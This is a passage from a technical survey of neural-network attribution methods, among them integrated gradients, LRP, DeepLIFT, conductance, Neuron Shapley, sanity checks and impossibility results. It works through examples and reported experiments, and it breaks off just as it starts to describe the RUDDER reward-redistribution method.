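A theorem from economics on dividing the cost of a shared project shows that only methods that integrate gradients along some path satisfy all four of completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. Among methods that use a single path, only the one that follows a straight line also preserves symmetry.

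An average over several paths can satisfy the same requirements as integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output to x1, while averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed attributes half to each input. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

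The axioms don't determine the baseline either. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an input with a near-zero score and no signal, such as a black image. The baseline must also lack signal because someone could slightly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and attributions computed from that baseline would reflect the microscope.

### Two networks that compute the same function

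Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT violate implementation invariance. Their counterexample consists of two networks:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 after the ReLU on x1 or before it. Both output zero when x1 is below 1, and their formulas are equal otherwise. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, both networks output 1. The scores below use a baseline of (0, 0) where a method needs one.

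| Method | x1, x2 in f | x1, x2 in g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP-0, bias left out of z_j | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP-0, bias included in z_j | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

Derivatives obey the chain rule exactly, so the result does not depend on the intermediate steps. The shares used by DeepLIFT and LRP do depend on where the network places its nonlinear steps. But the complaint does not apply to every version of LRP, as the last row shows. With the bias in the denominator, LRP-0 equals input times gradient and so gives f and g the same scores, although these no longer add up to the output.

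Depending on the starting weights, training may produce either of two networks that compute the same function, and an explanation of that function should not depend on which one it produces. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats this requirement and the finding that LRP and DeepLIFT violate it.

The requirement can't apply to hidden neurons in the same form. The first hidden neuron has an activation of 3 in f and 2 in g, and neither neuron has an exact counterpart in the other network. Anyone who wants to know which neurons to change cares about the implementation itself.

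### Conductance and internal influence

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to hidden neurons. They used the chain rule to split each input's score according to the neuron it passes through. The conductance of neuron y is the total that passes through it from all the inputs:

Cond_y(x) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂x_i) dα

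Dhamdhere and colleagues found this slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, moved the sum inside the integral and obtained a simpler expression:

Cond_y(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα

The neuron's score is the sum, along the path, of each small change in its activation multiplied by the output's sensitivity to the neuron at that point. Calculating the score this way needs only standard gradient operations. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) later applied this method to cross-encoders, transformers that take a search query and a document together as input and predict whether they match.

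In the example network, the path from (1, 0) to (1, 2) looks like this:

| x2 | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The output's sensitivities to a, b and c are 1, −1 and 2 throughout. Neuron a rises by 2, so its conductance is +2. Neuron b rises by 3, so its conductance is −3, and c falls by 1, so its conductance is −2. The three conductances add up to −3, the change in the output.

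LRP-0 gives the same neurons scores of 4, −3 and 0, which add up to the output of 1. Conductance instead accounts for the output's fall from 4 to 1, and c switching off caused 2 of that fall. For c, the LRP-0 score matches the effect of zero ablation, while conductance matches the effect of patching in its baseline activation. LRP-0 assigns a score of 4 to neuron a for its whole activation, while conductance assigns it 2 for the part it gained relative to the baseline.

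The credit for c depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), c is off along the whole path, and conductance gives exactly the LRP-0 scores. Using a baseline where c is on shows that c being off at the input mattered, but someone has to know or guess that such a baseline is the right comparison.

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, proposed a different measure for hidden neurons, called internal influence. It is the derivative of a chosen output with respect to the neuron's activation, averaged over a set of inputs. The set can be a single image, all the images of a class, or the points between a baseline and an input. The output can also be the difference between two class scores, such as "sports car" minus "convertible", which identifies the neurons that separate the two classes.

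Their version of implementation invariance suits hidden neurons better. It lets a neuron's score depend on how the input determines the neuron's activation and how that activation affects the output, but not on how the rest of the network is divided into layers.

The internal influence of a, b and c is 1, −1 and 2 over any set of inputs, because the output is a weighted sum of their activations. Neuron c gets +2 from internal influence but −2 from conductance. Raising its activation would raise the output, but its activation fell between the baseline and the input, which lowered the output.

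Dhamdhere and colleagues regard such disagreements in sign as errors. In their example, a network computes −x, so its output falls from 0 to −1 as x rises from 0 to 1, yet the internal influence of the last unit is +1. Leino and colleagues reply that this argument depends on completeness, which they see no reason to require of a sensitivity measure. They add that even in game theory, some measures of a voter's power don't satisfy it. They are right on this point, since influence measures what the first section called sensitivity, while conductance measures what it called contribution. But a sensitivity measure that ignores how active a neuron is will often mispredict the effect of removing it.

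### How well the scores found important neurons

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception-type image classifier with 5,484 filters in the layers they studied. They scored each filter, meaning all the neurons of one channel, by adding its neurons' scores together. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they removed high-conductance filters one at a time and compared the drop in the class score with several measures. They did the same for the 256 filters of a network that classifies sentences as positive or negative.

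| Measure | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Conductance easily beat internal influence, but the product of gradient and activation beat both and took much less compute. Dhamdhere and colleagues discount that result because removing one filter at a time is itself close to measuring a gradient. Their ablation also doesn't match conductance's baseline, because it switched a filter off, whereas conductance compares the filter's activation with its activation on a black image, which may not be zero.

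They also removed several filters together. Removing the filters with the highest conductance changed the predicted class after 3.7 filters on average, and only three of the 100 images needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for five images. They did not report a comparable figure for gradient times activation.

In a third experiment, they chose a few filters by each measure and trained a simple classifier on each selection to tell five classes apart. Averaged over four sets of classes, five filters chosen by conductance gave an accuracy of 69%, against 57% for gradient times activation and 49% for internal influence. With 20 filters, the gap was smaller, at 88% for conductance and 84% for gradient times activation. This is the best evidence in the paper that integrating along a path helps, though it concerns filters that are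 typical of a class, not those responsible for one prediction.

Leino and colleagues tested influence by keeping influential neurons instead of removing them. From the 4,096 units in the first fully connected layer of VGG16, another image classifier, they kept those with the strongest positive and negative influence on one class and set the rest to zero. The reduced networks often recognized the class better than the full one. The share of chainsaws recognized rose from 14% to 71%, and of pelicans from 65% to 95%, without loss of precision. When units were chosen by activation, the shares were only 21% and 79%. Keeping as few as 1% of the units could match the full network's performance on a class. The researchers searched for the numbers of positive and negative units that gave the best result, so influence alone did not determine how many were kept. The success of a small set also does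 not show that each unit in it matters, or that the removed units do nothing for other classes.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje used the baseline activations as the replacement values. In a digit classifier, with a black image as the baseline, they took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from their baseline values and reset them all to those values. They then compared the actual change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores.

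| Method | Mean error, first convolutional layer | Mean error, second convolutional layer | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Gradient times difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel in fully connected layers | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |

Increasing the steps from 10 to 100 did not help conductance. Only RevealCancel clearly improved on a single gradient, and the improvement was large only in the second layer. Shrikumar and colleagues caution that a single gradient would do worse in networks with more saturation, where a unit's effect has levelled off, and they note that better batching would speed up conductance. Two of them had also designed DeepLIFT. Still, RevealCancel predicted the effects of ablation best despite breaking implementation invariance, so satisfying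 more axioms did not bring greater faithfulness here.

### Shapley values for neurons

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's reward among its members. Each member's share is the average change in the reward when that member joins, taken over every order in which the members could join.

In the example network, an input of zero counts as absent. The output is 4 with x1 alone, −2 with x2 alone, and 1 with both. Input x1 adds 4 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.5. Input x2 adds −2 or −3, so its Shapley value is −2.5. These values add up to 1, as do the integrated gradients of 3 and −2, but they come from switching each input fully on instead of increasing the inputs gradually along a path. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes DeepSHAP, an approximation for inputs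 that takes less computation and averages DeepLIFT scores over many baselines.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, treated the filters of a trained image network as the members of the group. The reward V(S) is the performance of the network when only the filters in the set S work normally. Every other filter outputs its average over a set of validation images, and the weights stay fixed. For n filters, the value of filter i is

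φ_i = (1/n) · Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where the sum covers every set S without i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size. No other division of V satisfies three conditions together: a filter that never changes performance gets zero, interchangeable filters get equal values, and the values for a sum of two performance measures are the sums of the separate values. V can be accuracy, the recognition of one class or the success of an attack, so the score concerns behaviour over many inputs instead of one output.

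Conductance divides the full change in output among the units of each layer separately, while Neuron Shapley makes a single division among the filters of all layers. If unit u passes its value to unit v, and v alone determines the output, conductance gives the full change to both units, while the Shapley value gives half to each. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) handles this overlap within LRP by assigning relevance to complete routes from input to output. Units u and v then each have a relevance of 1, but so does the pair, which shows that the same relevance passes through both.

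The exact formula is out of reach for Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters. Ghorbani and Zou estimated it in three ways at once:

1. Draw a random order, remove the filters one by one, and credit each with the drop in performance at its removal. Average over many orders.
2. Stop when accuracy falls below 20%, and count the remaining filters as contributing nothing in that order. Removing about a tenth of the filters at random is enough to ruin the network, so this saves most of the work.
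3. Keep an upper and a lower bound on each filter's value, and continue sampling only the filters whose bounds still leave open whether they belong in the top 100.

In a smaller network, step 3 needed 8.7% of the samples of the plain procedure, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988. For Inception-v3, the calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 cores each. Ghorbani and Zou report about 45 million forward passes, but the run they describe, with 3,000 orders and mostly fewer than 1,500 removals in each, would need at most about 4.5 million, each on a batch of 128 images.

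The Neuron Shapley paper describes conductance as needing a similar amount of computation, at 19 hours and 46 million gradient passes, but that run treated each filter separately. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all the filters, so with the simpler formula, the paper's 100 images at 50 steps each should take about 5,000 passes. Neuron Shapley needs far more computation than conductance done that way.

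Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, and removing the top 30 cut it to chance level, while removing 20 random filters had no effect. When filters were ranked by conductance instead, twice as many had to be removed for the same drop in accuracy. For the class "carousel", removing the top 20 filters left an accuracy of 8% with Shapley values and 40% with conductance.

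Removing filters with negative Shapley values could improve a network. Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters of a network that guessed gender from faces by their effect on accuracy over a test set balanced by gender and race. On images not used for the scoring, removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy for black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. Removing filters chosen by conductance instead raised overall accuracy to 88.7%. In another experiment, an attack that alters images imperceptibly succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Removing 16 filters cut its success rate to 0.1%, but also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 74% to 67%. The modified network was still vulnerable to a new attack designed to account for the removal.

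These comparisons are somewhat biased toward the Shapley value, because it averages the effects of removing filters on the same performance measure that the test reports, whereas conductance explains individual outputs. The results still show that accounting for many combinations of removed filters finds sets whose removal is damaging but which conductance ranks lower.

### Redundant neurons

A network separate from the running example has output o = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1. Either unit is enough to bring the output to 1, so removing one changes nothing. A small change in either also has no effect, so input times gradient is zero for both. If the function is built as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), LRP-0 also gives both zero, because the ReLU is off and passes no relevance down. Judged by any of these scores, neither unit matters, yet removing both takes the output to 0.

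The Shapley value gives each unit one half, because it averages over both orders and whichever unit joins first adds 1 while the other adds 0. Conductance with a baseline of a = b = 0 also gives each unit one half, since both units rise together and the output stops rising halfway along the path. DeepLIFT gives the same split. Shrikumar and colleagues used this case in 2017 to argue against both gradients and single ablations.

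A score of one half doesn't show that the units are redundant, because with a = b = 1 the Shapley values are also one half each for (a + b)/2 and for min(a, b). Removing one unit lowers the output by 0 in the redundant case, by 0.5 for the average and by 1 for the minimum. Someone deciding which neurons to delete would need to know which case applies, and can't tell from one score per neuron.

Ghorbani and Zou tested the effect of redundancy by training a face network with dropout, which switches off random filters to discourage reliance on any one of them. The filters' Shapley values moved closer to zero and removing filters harmed the network less, but removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance.

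The last column below gives the scores for a and b when o = min(1, a + b) and a = b = 1.

| Method | What it shares out | Baseline | Passes needed | Redundant units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | the output | none chosen | one forward, one backward | 0 each |
| DeepLIFT | change in the output | a chosen input | two forward, one backward | ½ each |
| Conductance | change in the output, once per layer | a chosen input | typically 20 to 300 forward and backward | ½ each |
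| Internal influence | nothing; it averages sensitivity | none; a chosen set of inputs | one forward and backward per input | 0 each at this input; ½ each averaged from (0, 0) to (1, 1) |
| Neuron Shapley | performance over a dataset | each filter's average output | millions of forward passes for Inception-v3 | ½ each |

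## 2017 to 2026: tests and proofs that attributions can mislead

The methods described so far can give the same neuron different scores, and nobody knows the true scores for a trained network. From 2017 onwards, critics therefore tested the methods by making changes whose effects they knew in advance. They checked whether scores stayed the same when a change left the network's behaviour alone, and whether scores changed when it destroyed what the network had learned. Other critics proved that large families of methods cannot be used to answer certain questions reliably.

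### Shifting the inputs

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* describes adding a constant m to the inputs and subtracting w·m from the bias of each first-layer neuron, where w is the neuron's weight vector. The two changes cancel, so every activation, the output and the gradient stay the same.

In the example network, subtracting 1 from both inputs turns (1, 2) into (0, 1). Biases of 3 for neuron a, 1 for b and 0 for c keep the activations at 4, 3 and 0, but many of the input scores change.

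| Method | Scores for x1, x2 before | Scores for x1, x2 after |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Input times gradient | 3, −2 | 0, −1 |
| LRP-0, bias left out of z_j | 3, −2 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3, −2 | 0, −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted with the data | 3, −2 | 3, −2 |

The paper tested this on a digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and an accuracy of 98.3%. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other took values from −1 to 0. Gradients gave identical heatmaps for the two versions, while input times gradient, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero did not. Integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline also gave identical heatmaps, because the value for black shifted along with the other pixel values. Its heatmaps differed when the researchers added a chequered pattern to the inputs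 instead of a single number.

They could also choose what the heatmap would show. For input times gradient, the shift that produces a desired set of scores is those scores divided by the gradient, minus the input. They used a drawing of a cat as the desired scores and limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed readable. A cat was then visible in the heatmaps that input times gradient, LRP and integrated gradients produced for the digit. PatternAttribution, a relative of LRP that estimates its reference points from the covariance of the data, was unaffected.

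One reply is that the shift changes what zero means. When values run from −1 to 0, zero is the brightest value instead of black, so a method that treats zero as "absent" makes a different comparison. The objection is therefore more about hidden baselines than faulty arithmetic. Normalising the data to undo the shift would fix many of the methods but, according to the paper, only for shifts someone has anticipated.

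The LRP-0 scores of the hidden neurons are 4, −3 and 0 in both versions, because the first layer cancels the shift. The same problem can arise one layer up. If neuron a had an activation of 14 instead of 4 and the output had a bias of −10, the network would compute the same function, but a's contribution would be 14. ReLU neurons have a natural "off" value of zero, but units with other activation functions may not. Subtracting a unit's average activation, or its activation in a baseline run, removes the constant.

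### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made changes that should alter the scores. They ran three tests:

1. Replace the weights of the top layer with random ones, then those of the layer below, and so on down to the input. Compare the heatmap with the original after each step.
2. Randomise one layer at a time and leave the others as they were.
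3. Train a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested the image classifier Inception v3, which it randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks for digits and clothing. It compared heatmaps using rank correlations, with and without the signs of the scores, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch.

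Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients, passed the test because their attributions changed when the network's weights were randomised. The attributions from guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed. For input times gradient and integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several steps of randomisation, and the correlation with the original attributions stayed high when signs were ignored. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

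Adebayo and colleagues explain that multiplying the gradient by the input leaves the input's structure in the result, even if the gradient is noise. They also found that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces pictures much like some of these heatmaps. A convincing heatmap is therefore weak evidence that a method reflects the network.

In the example network, replacing the output weights 1, −1 and 2 with random weights −1, 1 and 2 changes the hidden neurons' LRP-0 scores from 4, −3 and 0 to −4, 3 and 0. Only the signs change, so a comparison of absolute values would miss the difference. Neuron c scores zero whatever its output weight is, because it is off. A correct method should keep that zero, so its scores can't change completely when only the upper layers are random.

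Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, make this argument in general. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a feature, randomising the layers above them can't make the output depend on it. When they randomised everything above layer 12 in the image classifier VGG-16, regions such as the surface of a lake had little relevance both before and after. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry activations past the randomised layer, and the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. If randomisation changes a network only a little, a faithful explanation of it should also change only a little.

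Their other objection is that noisy heatmaps do well on the test. SSIM contains the covariance of the two heatmaps, so two unrelated random pictures get a nearly ideal result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, and may pass the test partly for that reason. In a video of an athlete lifting a barbell, Samek and colleagues show that the gradient of VGG-16's "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score itself.

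Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test, which replaced patches of the image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effects better than gradients, input times gradient and integrated gradients did, roughly the reverse of the ranking under randomisation. Several of these researchers had helped develop LRP and so had an interest in the outcome, but their argument about noise does not depend on LRP. The occlusion result is harder to interpret, because guided backpropagation may do well by outlining objects, and covering the only object in a photograph is likely to lower the score of whichever class is correct.

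The critics accept that explanations should depend on the weights, but they object to using the test to rank methods or as the only reason to discard one. A heatmap that stays nearly identical while the output changes is still a bad sign.

The test can be adapted into a useful control for hidden neurons by ranking them by the size of their LRP-0 scores, then recomputing the ranking with the layers above randomised. A neuron's activation is a factor in the size of its score, so the ranking is partly a ranking by activation. Randomising the layers above does not change that activation, so comparing the two rankings would show how much of the original comes from what those layers have learned.

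### Why the z-plus rule loses track of the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested LRP itself, which Adebayo and colleagues had not done. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt and colleagues reported that the z-plus rule failed badly and explained why.

Under the z-plus rule, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below in shares that are never negative and add up to 1. The shares for one layer form a matrix, with one column for each upper neuron, and the backward pass multiplies these matrices together. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and the matrix is the same each time:

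Z = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6]

The first upper neuron passes 0.7 and 0.3 of its relevance to the two neurons below, and the second passes 0.4 and 0.6. The explanation for class A starts with all the relevance on the first upper neuron, and the explanation for class B starts with all of it on the second.

| Matrix | Scores for class A | Scores for class B | Difference in the first score |
|---|---|---|---|
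| Z | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Z² | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Z⁴ | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 | 0.008 |

Each layer mixes the two explanations and shrinks the difference between them to 0.3 of its previous size. Both columns approach about (0.571, 0.429). A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector has rank one, and multiplying it by any starting relevance gives the same pattern, up to scale.

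Sixt and colleagues proved that this also happens for long products of different non-negative matrices, provided the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. The columns span a cone, each multiplication gives new columns inside it, and the cone narrows to a line. In their simulation with matrices the size of VGG-16's layers, the columns all pointed in the same direction, within the precision of the computer's arithmetic, after seven multiplications of positive matrices. Convolutions mix relevance more slowly because each filter covers only a small area.

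Negative shares can prevent the collapse. Suppose the first neuron passes down shares of 2 and −1, and the second passes down −1 and 2. Each pair also adds up to 1, but after four layers the scores are 41 and −40 for class A and −40 and 41 for class B. The classes are easy to tell apart, but the scores are far larger than the output they are supposed to divide. A rule can lose class information by discarding negative contributions, or produce huge scores that cancel out by keeping them.

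Sixt and colleagues measured the collapse on 200 images with a small six-layer network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In one test, they compared the heatmaps for the correct class and a random class. SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that collapsed and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In another test, they started the backward pass with pairs of random relevance vectors and measured the cosine similarity between the results, where 1 means the same direction. Under z-plus, the median was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

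| Method | Collapse towards one pattern? |
|---|---|
| z-plus, deep Taylor decomposition | yes, as the theorem predicts |
| LRP-alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | yes, in the experiments |
| LRP-alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | less on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50; noisier heatmaps |
| PatternAttribution | yes, more slowly |
| LRP-0, input times gradient | no |
| DeepLIFT | no |
| Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion | no, since none of them modifies the backward pass in this way |

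DeepLIFT avoids this collapse because relevance can change sign as it passes backward through the layers. In a test that kept positive and negative relevance separate, DeepLIFT collapsed too.

Combining rules helped only partly. With LRP-0 in the fully connected layers of VGG-16 and alpha-beta in the layers below, the choice of class could change how strongly the heatmap highlighted each region, but not the details within it. On ResNet-50, the combination did not prevent the collapse. Another remedy subtracts the heatmap for all other classes from the heatmap for the chosen class. This makes small differences visible, but the underlying backward pass still loses the information. Sixt and colleagues did not test LRP-gamma, which keeps some negative relevance but comes closer to z-plus as γ grows.

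In their view, so few users had noticed because most test images contain one object, so nobody asks for a second explanation. Some uses may not need a second explanation either. If only local signs of disease matter in a brain scan, a map of those signs can be useful whichever class it explains. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that such maps represent the input information used in a decision, rather than scores of the inputs. On that reading, the maps may still be informative, but they don't assign credit.

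The effect on a hidden neuron depends on its depth. Relevance for a neuron near the output has passed through few matrices, so it can still differ between classes. In early layers, z-plus would select almost the same neurons for "cat" as for "dog" in one photograph. Averaging over many cat photographs and many dog photographs could still give two different lists, but only because the matrices depend on the activations, which differ between the two sets of images. Readers could easily mistake such lists for evidence that the neurons support different classes.

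### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, whereas collapse affects particular backward rules. Linear here means that when a function is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the same score as it would from its own function alone. The baseline can be one input or a whole dataset.

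The question is whether the scores can show how the output responds when one feature changes near the current input. A loan applicant, for example, needs to know whether a higher credit score would help. The user sees only the attributions and chooses between two possibilities, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the probability of choosing the first when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing the second when it is true. Each is calculated for the network that makes it lowest.

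The theorem states that for a complete and linear method, specificity and sensitivity cannot add up to more than 1, which tossing a coin also achieves, however the user makes the decision. The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously in a neighbourhood of its present value, that the baseline lies partly outside this neighbourhood, and that the networks can represent enough piecewise linear functions, as ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size can.

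The following two functions of one input show the reason.

| | ReLU(x − 1) | x − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at x = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at x = 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Score at 2 under any complete method, baseline 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative at 2 | 1 | −1 |

Completeness requires the score to equal the difference between the outputs at 2 and 0. That difference doesn't determine whether the function is rising or falling at 2, because a flexible network can combine any slope there with any value far away. With several inputs, the same construction works for each one because of linearity. Bilodeau and colleagues also show the converse, that networks with different scores can behave identically near the input.

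The derivative answers the question correctly for very small changes. For larger changes, they recommend trying many changed inputs and recording the output. They also found that complete and linear methods performed poorly on average, both over a family of random polynomials and on eight standard datasets. These average results matter because the theorem concerns the worst case and does not show that the scores are useless on a typical network. The theorem also does not apply to someone who only wants to know how the output differs from its baseline value.

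Whether LRP satisfies the theorem's premises depends on the rule and on the biases. In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 is linear and is complete for a baseline of zero, but such networks are not flexible enough for the theorem to apply. If the network has a single input that takes only positive values, it can only represent a straight line through zero, so the sign of the score always matches the sign of the slope.

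With biases, the usual LRP rules don't strictly meet the premises. LRP-0 isn't complete if it includes the bias in z_j, and if it leaves the bias out, its scores add up to the output instead of the change from a baseline. LRP-epsilon isn't complete because its epsilon term absorbs some relevance. The z-plus rule isn't linear. At (4, 3), it gives x1 a score of 1 for the function x1 − x2, but a score of 4 for the function x1 alone.

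LRP can still mislead, even though the theorem doesn't cover it. With a single input, any rule that passes all the relevance down assigns that input the whole output. The output is 1 for both functions in the table, so such a rule can't distinguish the rising function from the falling one. LRP-0 with the bias included gets the direction right because it doesn't conserve relevance. It assigns the input 2 for the rising function and −2 for the falling one.

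The argument also applies to hidden neurons if their activations are treated as inputs to the rest of the network. It causes no difficulty at the last hidden layer of the example network, because the rest is a weighted sum, and the sign of each weight shows whether raising that neuron's activation would raise or lower the output. In earlier layers, a neuron's conductance gives its share of the output's change from the baseline, but doesn't necessarily show the direction of its effect at the current input.

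*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a limit on feature rankings. When features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders, so no ranking of all the features can be both faithful to each model and the same across models. The core of the proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. The result is a problem for anyone who reads a ranking as a fact about the data, but less of a problem for assigning credit within a single network, where the ranking only has to be right for that network.

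### Deriving the rules from a game or a flow

Critics also complained that LRP's rules were ad hoc and that users could pick whichever one gave the heatmap they liked. Deep Taylor decomposition had justified the z-plus rule but not the general alpha-beta rule. In 2026, two papers derived both rules from one principle.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) builds on a proof by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of a two-player game. Play starts at the output and moves back towards the inputs. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is can stop, for a payoff of zero, or continue to the layer below. Stopping is better when the neuron's incoming sum is negative, so the game reproduces the ReLU. A positive weight leaves the turn with the same player, and a negative weight passes it to the opponent.

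In the example network, the first player stops at c. Each remaining route counts for the absolute value of the product of its weights. For x1, the route through a counts 2 for the first player, and the route through b counts 1 for the same player because its two negative weights pass the turn over and back. For x2, the route through a counts 1 for the first player, and the route through b counts 2 for the opponent. Subtracting the opponent's total from the first player's gives 3 for x1 and −1 for x2, which is the gradient.

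A second version of the game, which separates positive and negative contributions, produces the alpha-beta rule. Within each group, the player prefers large contributions but gets a bonus for spreading its choices. The best strategy is to choose each neuron with a probability proportional to its contribution raised to the power 1/τ, where τ, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. At τ = 1, the probabilities are the ordinary LRP shares, so contributions of 3 and 1 get 75% and 25%. At τ = 0.5 they get 90% and 10%, and at τ = 2 about 63% and 37%. The constants α and β weight the two groups, and ε becomes an extra option to stop.

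The game also offers another way to run the randomisation test, and the paper uses it to compare the probabilities of whole routes through the network instead of heatmaps. These probabilities differed between trained and randomised networks even when the heatmaps looked alike, so some of the insensitivity arises when the method adds up the routes that end at each pixel. One modified alpha-beta rule also located objects better than all the alternatives on an image transformer, but that test measures only where the heatmap points, not whether the scores match the effects of changing the network.

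Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, treat relevance as a flow from the output back to the inputs that must be conserved at every neuron. Among all such flows, they select the one with the lowest relative entropy to a chosen reference. Relative entropy is a standard measure of how much two ways of dividing a quantity differ. Using the positive contributions as the reference gives z-plus, using the signed contributions gives LRP-0 (with an extended definition of entropy), and another choice gives alpha-beta.

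This derivation proves that the reference and conservation together determine the rule. But the selected flow has zero relative entropy, so it copies the shares in the reference exactly. Choosing between positive and signed contributions as the reference is therefore the same as choosing between z-plus and LRP-0.

The approach does lead to new rules. One measures closeness separately for each connection and finds the flow by repeated adjustment. Another sets the balance between positive and negative contributions separately for each neuron, so that a more active neuron passes more of its relevance to the inputs that excited it. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier whose hidden values can be negative, this second rule was the most faithful of those tested. But its scores are never negative, so they can't identify a neuron that lowers the output, such as b.

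Gibaru and Nyiri also measured stability on VGG-16. Random changes to the input with a standard deviation of 0.00001 altered the LRP-0 heatmap by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules. A user who wants signed scores may therefore have to accept less stable ones.

Xiong and colleagues address a different part of the complaint, that LRP papers often describe a procedure without defining what it measures. They derive the algorithm from their definition of relevance as a sum over routes. In the example network, x1 has a relevance of 1 through b, and b has a relevance of −3, so the relevance of x1 given b is −1/3, which is the share LRP-0 assigns. The definition makes scores from different layers comparable, but the shares still come from the chosen rule.

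All three accounts leave the user to choose the constants, the reference or the shares. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution to unstated choices like these, including the baseline, the perturbation method and the backward rule. Stating these choices makes a score interpretable but doesn't show that the choices suit the purpose.

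## From 2018: sharing out a delayed reward over time

The methods described so far divide a network's output among its inputs or neurons. In 2018, researchers in Linz used the same idea to divide a reward among the steps of a task.

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and receives rewards. Training adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. One run through the task is an episode, and the total reward from that run is the return. The reward often comes long after the actions that led to it. In the Atari game Bowling, a turn lasts more than 200 frames and the points arrive only at the end.

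Monte Carlo methods estimate the value of an action by averaging the returns of the episodes that contain it. Everything else that happens in those episodes adds noise to the average. Temporal-difference methods instead update the estimate for one step from the estimate for the next, so information about a late reward is slow to reach earlier steps.

### Rewards from changes in a prediction

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, turned the search for the responsible actions into a prediction problem. Their method has four steps:

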